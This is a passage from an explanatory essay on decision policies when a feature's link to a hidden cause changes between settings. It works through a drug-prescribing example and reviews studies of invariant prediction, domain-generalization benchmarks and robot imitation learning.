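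A second, stable clue can show how often the marker matches the variant in a new region, which is q in the binary example. The marker and the earlobes agree for a share of patients equal to 0.25 + 0.5q. The doctor can therefore work out q by counting agreements, if he knows that earlobe shape still matches the variant three times in four and that half of patients still carry the variant. If the clues agree for only 30 per cent of patients, q is 0.1. The doctor can then do the opposite of what the marker indicates and succeed with 90 per cent of patients, without having seen any responses in that region. Fifty files are enough to distinguish 30 per cent agreement from the 70 per cent at home.

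Reweighting led to the wrong conclusion from the same files. Here, knowing which clue is stable prevents that error. Zuo and Wang mention a related method by Eastwood and colleagues (2023), which uses predictions from stable features in place of the missing outcomes to relearn how to use the unstable features.

### Measuring the variant, or borrowing from two places

The most direct remedy is to test for the variant. If the laboratory tests every patient before the doctor prescribes, the hidden confounder becomes an ordinary feature. The policy then succeeds with every patient in the binary example and gets an average reward of 1.128 per patient in the continuous one, regardless of how the marker behaves.

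Testing everyone may be too expensive, but testing a sample can be enough. A research hospital that tests its patients can estimate m(x, u, a), the expected response of a patient with file x and variant status u to drug a. This function is the same everywhere. Hospitals in the new region can estimate the share of carriers among patients with each kind of file by testing a few hundred people, without giving any of them a drug. Averaging m over carriers and non-carriers, weighted by their shares, gives the expected response to each drug for each kind of file in the new region.

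In the region with the reversed marker, the doctor would learn from the sample that about 10 per cent of people with a high reading are carriers. The doctor would then give such patients the new drug and succeed with 90 per cent of them. Testing every patient would raise this to 100 per cent, so each further test would add 0.1 successful treatments on average.

Liao and colleagues generalize this use of separate data sources, calling the extra variable W. W may be a step between the action and the reward, or a "negative outcome", which the action does not affect, as a drug does not affect a person's genes. In one data source, the reward must depend on the file, the action and W in the same way as in the new region. Another source must have the same distribution of W as the new region. Neither source has to resemble the new region in every respect.

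Their main concern is a harder case, in which an unrecorded variable also influenced past prescriptions. The research hospital's averages are then biased, and the method needs instruments: recorded variables that shift W or the choice of action but are unrelated to the hidden causes. A temporary shortage of one drug might serve. With instruments Z1 and Z2, the doctor looks for a function h that satisfies

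E[h(W, A, X) − R | Z1, Z2] = 0

in the research hospital. Errors caused by the hidden variable average out because the instruments carry no information about it. If the instruments vary richly enough to tell any two candidate functions apart, only the true response function solves the equation. Averaging h over the new region's distribution of W then gives the expected reward of each action there.

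The method still requires care with the blood marker. Liao and colleagues allow the source that supplies the reward function to differ from the new region in how the actions, W and the instruments arise. The file's features may also arise differently, but only if they share no hidden cause with the reward. A marker whose link to an unmeasured variant changes violates this condition, so the variant or a substitute for it must be measured.

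With finite data, many functions fit the equations almost equally well. The algorithm keeps them all and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. If the functions are linear in a fixed number of terms, d, and the data cover the situations that would arise under the best policy, the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/N), where N is the size of the smallest data set. Weak instruments and poor coverage widen the gap.

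Liao and colleagues tested the approach on simulated bandits with between 250 and 16,000 records per source. As the data grew, the typical error in the estimated rewards fell from about 1.7 to 0.085, while the errors of four simpler methods levelled off. Using only one source or the other left an error of about 0.24 or 0.37, pooling both without adjustment left about 0.31, and combining them correctly but ignoring the hidden influence on past actions left about 0.30. The researchers generated the data from a model that satisfies their assumptions, and they report no test on real records.

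### Relearning from results in the new region

The doctor can correct the policy as outcomes come in from patients in the new region. In the binary example, this could be very fast. Suppose the doctor initially gives a reversal a 10 per cent chance and considers only q = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Each failure of the marker policy multiplies the odds of a reversal by 9, and each success divides them by 9. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 9:1 once there have been two more failures than successes, which takes an average of 2.5 patients in a reversed region.

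But the response arrives a few weeks after the prescription. If 40 new patients come in each week and a response takes six weeks, the doctor treats 240 patients before seeing the first result. The marker policy succeeds with about 24 of them, while the earlobe policy would have succeeded with about 180. Almost all of this loss comes from the delay, and a better learning algorithm cannot reduce that part. A doctor who expects a long delay could start with the earlobe policy and switch to the marker policy if early results support it. If the link turns out to be unchanged, this lowers the chance of success by 0.15 for each patient treated under the earlobe policy.

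Relearning can also be slow because the algorithm gives old records too much weight. Suppose it merges the new results with 1,000 home records and follows whichever rule has worked best for each combination of clues. Among home patients whose clues disagreed, the marker was right in 150 more cases than the earlobes. In the reversed region, each new patient reduces this lead by 0.65 on average, so the algorithm needs about 231 patients to stop following the marker when the clues disagree. It needs about 4,330 to learn that the clues are usually wrong when they agree. Counting each home record as one hundredth of a new one would cut these numbers to about 2 and 43, but it would also discard useful evidence in regions that resemble home.

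These calculations are easier because one drug works exactly when the other fails. Usually, a bad result with one drug doesn't show whether the other would work better. If patients with high readings respond badly to the old drug, the new drug might suit them better, or everyone in the region might respond badly to both. In the second case, the original choice of drug may still be right, as the fourth section showed. The doctor can find out only by giving some of these patients the new drug.

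Such trials lower the success rate even where nothing has changed, from 90 to 86 per cent if the doctor gives a random 5 per cent of patients the drug that the policy advises against. The doctor could avoid most of this loss by trying the other drug only after results become worse than expected, but would then discover a reversal later. The doctor could also miss a reversal hidden by another change, for example if better nursing improves every patient's response while the marker starts to point to the wrong drug.

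## How often does this happen outside constructed examples?

Every remedy for an unstable feature has a drawback, whether lost reward, the need for a laboratory test or weeks of waiting for results. How much of a drawback a doctor should accept depends on how often the feature's link to a hidden cause changes. In the two worked examples, leaving out the marker became the better choice once the chance of a complete reversal passed about 19 per cent in one and 27.5 per cent in the other. The examples don't show whether the actual chance is above or below these thresholds.

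The best evidence would be records of real decisions from many places, with the known probability of choosing each action. Some of those places would also have measured the hidden variable, so that analysts could see how its link to the feature changes between places. Most studies lack at least one of these elements. Many include no actions and show only whether a prediction learned in one place remains accurate in another.

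### Warfarin doses on four continents

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested policies on the warfarin records mentioned in the first section. The records cover about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, and they include the dose that suited each patient best. The researchers turned them into a bandit problem:

- **Features.** They kept the ten features that best predict the right dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic.
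- **Actions.** The policy chooses a low, medium or high dose, with boundaries that put a third of the right doses in each range.
- **Reward.** It depends on the distance between the patient's right dose and the median of the chosen range.
- **Environments.** The records don't name the continent, so the researchers sorted the 21 groups into four clusters by the racial make-up of their patients. They believe the clusters roughly match the continents.

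The preprint defines the reward as the distance, so the worst dose would get the highest reward. The intended reward is presumably the negative of the distance, because the preprint treats a higher reward as better and the simulated prescriber favours doses close to the one it predicts.

A simulated prescriber, not a real doctor, chose the doses in this experiment. Because the right dose is known for every patient, the researchers could calculate the reward for all three dose ranges, then hide the rewards for those the prescriber didn't choose. The prescriber predicted the dose from body mass index alone and chose each range with a probability proportional to exp(1/(2 × distance)), where distance is the gap between the prediction and the range's median. If the doses are in milligrams per week, a range 5 mg from the prediction is only about 5 per cent more likely to be chosen than one 10 mg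 away. The simulated records would then be much closer to a randomised trial than an ordinary hospital's records are, which makes the invariance test easier.

The researchers held out each cluster in turn and trained policies on the other three. They compared policies using feature sets that did well in the invariance test, policies using the feature sets with the highest training reward, and a policy using all ten features. All performed about equally well in every held-out cluster. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so small differences are hard to judge.

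Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not differ enough for invariance to matter. Another possible reason is that the recorded features, which included the two genetic factors, may contain the important causes of the reward. If they do, pooling the data and using every feature should work, as the fifth section explained. The experiment is therefore a real case in which pooling did no visible harm, but it does not test what happens when an important cause is missing.

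### Hiding the genes and planting a feature

In a second experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues created the missing cause. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the right dose from the two genetic factors, then replaced those factors in the patients' records with an artificial feature. This feature equaled the genetic prediction multiplied by a number γₑ that differed between clusters. The simulated prescriber now used both this feature and body mass index.

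Within one cluster, the planted feature predicts the dose unusually well because it is the genetic prediction on a different scale, with no noise added. Suppose the training clusters had multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 (invented values). A learner that merged them would use one compromise conversion from feature to dose. In a new cluster with a multiplier of −1, that conversion would raise the dose for patients whose genes predict a lower one and reduce it for patients whose genes predict a higher one.

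In most of the held-out clusters, the invariant policies now earned more than the other two kinds. They came close to an oracle, a version of the method that was given the feature to avoid. The exception was the third cluster, where the algorithm kept the planted feature. Saengkyongam and colleagues think the other three clusters may have differed too little for the test to detect the changing link.

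They also tested whether the p-values from the invariance test were informative beyond pass or fail, by dividing the feature sets into four groups according to how well their policies did in training. Within each group, policies based on sets with higher p-values tended to get higher rewards in the held-out cluster. The pattern was strongest in the fourth cluster, which also had the largest gap between the invariant policies and the others.

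This experiment does concern policies, and the hidden confounder is partly real, since the genes are real measurements that help predict how much warfarin a patient needs. But the researchers invented both the feature's link to the genes and the way it changed. The experiment therefore shows that the repair can work on realistic patients, but not how often such a feature occurs. Hiding the genes without adding an invented feature would have come closer to answering that, because the researchers could then have checked whether race or some clinical measurement became misleading by itself.

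The clusters may also violate one of the method's assumptions. They differ in racial make-up by design, so the genetic variants may be more common in some than in others. If the remaining features don't account for that difference, no invariant set exists (see the third section). The comparison with the oracle can't reveal this problem, because the oracle has the same limitation.

### Sixteen tasks where more features helped

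The strongest evidence against expecting frequent reversals comes from research on prediction. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) covers 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has several domains, such as groups of people or places, so a model can be trained on some and tested on another.

They sorted the features of each task by what research and expert advice suggested about cause and effect. In predicting whether someone has a diagnosis of diabetes, for example, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. Obesity and diet went into a wider group of "arguably causal" features, because diabetes can affect them too. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on different groups of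 features:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Using all features gave a significantly smaller drop in accuracy between domains than using the causes alone | 7 of 16 |
| Models using the causes alone often did little more than predict the most common outcome | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |

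The last row is surprising because, in two of those five tasks, models that used only the effects did extremely badly in the new domain. Features that predict badly in a new domain on their own can evidently still help when combined with others.

Nastl and Hardt also tried methods designed to find stable relationships. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where they tried it.

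These results are evidence against using only features that cause the outcome. They are less direct evidence about invariant sets, which can also include features that don't cause it, such as earlobe shape.

Some of the robustness checks come closer to the doctor's question. Nastl and Hardt added one feature at a time to the arguably causal ones, and accuracy in the new domain stayed about the same or improved. They also tested whether any of 500 random sets of features per task did significantly better than the full set. If a single feature had done great damage, some of the sets without it should have done so, although a random set also leaves out useful features, which could hide smaller damage.

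A few sets did stand out in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. It is surprising that this feature would be harmful, since the skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly. Causes can also be unstable, like the marker in the third section that also slowed drug breakdown, but Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result.

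Nastl and Hardt neither measured a hidden confounder nor ruled one out, and they note that the relationships between the causal features and the outcome might be confounded. All 16 tasks also involve only prediction, with no choice of actions. In the fourth section, the relation between the marker and the average reward could stay the same while the better drug for each reading changed, so a benchmark that records outcomes without treatments could miss such a failure.

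Nastl and Hardt offer one possible explanation for their results. They argue that the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others if all the domains are positively reweighted versions of one another. As the fifth section explained, this is correct when the weights depend only on the features, but not for every reweighting. The region with the reversed marker is a reweighted version of the home hospital, in which the 675 patients with two correct clues count as 75 and the 75 for whom only the earlobe clue is correct count as 675. The explanation therefore applies only if links like the marker's don't change.

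### Which features actually shifted

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's published plots for the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage.

Many features that Nastl and Hardt had counted as causal or arguably causal were among those that shifted most, including race and place of birth in a task about income. Many of the other features hardly shifted. A model that used every feature could therefore rely on some that were stable without being causes, much like earlobe shape.

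Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. Their plots don't show which explanation is right, and they don't rule out a third, that the same cause has different effects in different places.

To show when the result would go the other way, they simulated an outcome

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones and s sets the strength and direction of their link to the outcome. The models learned with s = 1. With s still at 1 in the test, the model using all features did better, and with s = −1, the model using x alone did better.

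The extra features can do harm here even if the link only weakens. Suppose r is independent of x and averages 0, and let B be the variance of b·r. Apart from the noise, the average squared error of the full model is (1 − s)²B, because it uses s = 1. The model using x alone has an error of s²B, because it leaves out r. The two errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the smaller model is better once the link loses more than half its strength. The good performance of all features in the 16 tasks is therefore evidence against substantial weakening as well as complete reversals, at least for the features that mattered most.

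### Accuracy on the line

A broader objection is that the usual tests may leave out the changes that cause failures. Researchers often train many models and plot each one's accuracy in a new setting against its accuracy in the original setting. The points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". This suggests that whatever improves accuracy in the original setting also improves it in new ones.

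The example with two clues shows what an unstable feature would do to this plot. Suppose different policies follow the marker for different shares of the patients whose clues disagree, and follow the earlobes for the rest. The last column is for a test population in which 90 per cent of patients come from a place like home and 10 per cent from the region with the reversed marker:

| Share of disagreements decided by the marker | Success at home | Where q = 0.8 | Where q = 0.1 | Mixed test population |
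|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.425 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

If the marker is only slightly less predictive in the new environment, the points form a rising line. If its relationship to reward reverses, the line falls steeply, because policies that do better in the training environment do worse in the new one. A test that produces a rising line therefore cannot show an advantage from dropping the marker, because dropping it has no advantage in that test.

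Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a change of setting reveals a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that when those conditions hold, models' accuracy in the original setting should not have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy in the new one. Yet most of the leading datasets they audited for such tests still showed that correlation. In a later version of the abstract, they add that a few datasets do meet the conditions, and recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

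Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses animal photographs to illustrate the concern. If most cows in the training images stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. A test set in which most cows still stand on grass would not expose this mistake, however many new photographs it contained.

This criticism weakens the benchmarks more as tests of invariant methods than as evidence of how often links reverse. A benchmark without reversals can't show whether those methods work when links reverse, but the absence of reversals from many datasets is evidence that they are uncommon, provided the datasets resemble the settings where people will use the models. If researchers select a benchmark because it contains a reversal, they can use it to compare methods but not to estimate how often reversals occur.

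A rising line can also hide failures in part of a population. In the table, the mixed population's line rises even though one patient in ten comes from a region where following the marker is disastrous. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this problem in standard image-style benchmarks and other widely used tests of changed settings. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test examples for subsets on which accuracy on the line fails to hold. They report subsets, sometimes containing more than half of the usual test set, on which models with higher accuracy in the original setting had lower accuracy.

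The method searches for subsets with this property, so finding some is not surprising. The finding means more if the examples in a subset have something recognisable in common, as the researchers say they do. Even then, the finding is about predictions, and a falling line does not identify a hidden common cause.

Even among benchmarks that do contain spurious correlations, a remedy that does well on one can do poorly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published results on several image datasets, scoring each method by its accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. Scores on two popular datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. So a doctor can't assume that a method that handles misleading backgrounds in bird photographs will also handle a misleading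 blood marker.

### Is hidden confounding to blame?

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) accept that using all features tends to work best and argue that hidden confounding is the reason. In their model, a hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome, and the environment changes how common that variable's values are. Adding features that reflect the hidden variable then helps, even if those features don't affect the outcome.

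In the earlobe example from the third section, a person with the earlobe shape typical of carriers had a 75 per cent chance of being a carrier at home, but only 25 per cent in a region where the variant was rarer. Now suppose the file records five such traits, each right three times in four and independent of the others given the variant. If all five indicate a carrier, the odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1 at home and 27 to 1 in the region where 10 per cent of people are carriers. The chance of being a carrier falls only from 99.6 to 96.4 per cent. Enough stable clues nearly reveal the hidden variable, so a change in how common it is matters much less.

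That argument holds only if every trait's link to the variant stays the same. It supports adding features when the population changes, but not when the change alters that link, as it does for the marker.

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden confounding in eight tabular datasets from the same collection that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They found that the features, the outcomes and the relations between them all changed between environments, and took this as a sign that a hidden confounder had changed. But other causes could produce the same pattern. For instance, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and a rule can change who receives them without affecting any of the recorded features. The researchers did not measure a confounder in any of the datasets, and asked the language model GPT-4o for examples of what the confounders might be.

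Reddy and colleagues used mutual information to measure how much the outcome still depends on the environment once the features are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can't exceed 1 bit, but they report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets. These estimates can't be correct on the usual scale, so they are a poor basis for judging how large the changes were.

Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The table shows average accuracy in new environments for five learning methods. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments:

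| Method | Causes only | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from adding features beyond the few that are certainly causes. Then adding all the remaining features helped two methods and slightly hurt three. These results favour using every feature slightly less than Nastl and Hardt's do, possibly because Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each method, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. In later conference slides, Reddy and colleagues report 80.9 per cent for the neural network in new environments and 65.5 per cent for invariant risk minimisation, so ordinary training still scores higher than that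 invariant method.

### Hospitals and classrooms

We might most expect a feature to change its meaning in medicine, because a hospital's records reflect its own practices. Suppose staff give intensive care to every pneumonia patient with some dangerous condition. If the care works well, those patients may die less often than others, and the condition will look protective in the records. Among patients who stay at home without that care, the same condition would predict a higher risk of death. The sign flips because of treatment, not a hidden common cause, and recording the care each patient received could remove the confusion.

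Nastl and Hardt point to two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital when the clinical information system changes. A new system might code or time a measurement differently, so the same entry would mean something else. Both examples concern predictions, and neither establishes that a hidden confounder is responsible. But the full set of features still did best on clinical tasks among the 16, such as hospital readmission and sepsis.

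Evidence about the effects of actions is scarcer. Nastl and Hardt mention research on class sizes, in which smaller classes seemed to improve results in Tennessee but much less so in California. Such a difference in an action's effect matters more to a policy than a change in average results. Smaller classes also cost more, so a smaller benefit could change which choice is best even if it remained positive. But the example only shows a difference in the size of an average effect. It does not involve a feature that indicates who benefits in one state and who is harmed in the other.

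The HeartSteps trial from the fourth section is closer to what the doctor needs, because it randomized actions and measured real rewards. But the analysis did not show that the effect of a walking suggestion changed sign between people, or that a hidden variable linked to app use made the effect differ. Both would have to be true for the trial to be a real example of the marker's failure.

### A robot that learns from demonstrations

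Robot policies can also learn the wrong cue. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) studies robots that learn to handle objects by copying recorded demonstrations. If some visible detail happens to be paired with a particular movement in the demonstrations, a robot may learn to rely on that detail. It will then choose the wrong movement when the pairing changes.

After a robot attempts a task several times, Agia's method, CUPID, traces the robot's successes and failures to individual training demonstrations. It does this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Someone can then remove harmful demonstrations or select more of the useful ones before retraining the robot. One group of experiments applies the method to spurious correlations in the demonstrations.

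These experiments concern actions, so they are closer to the doctor's problem than a prediction benchmark is. But the robot learns by imitation, not from logged rewards, and an accidental pairing in the demonstrations can arise without a hidden variable that affects both the cue and the chance of success. People may have recorded one combination more often than another. In that case, more balanced demonstrations can remove the association, but a doctor cannot use balancing to remove the effect of a genetic variant that raises a blood marker in one region and lowers it in the next. The method also needs the robot to try the task and sometimes fail, which is usually acceptable for a robot arm in a laboratory but for the doctor would mean waiting for patients to respond badly.
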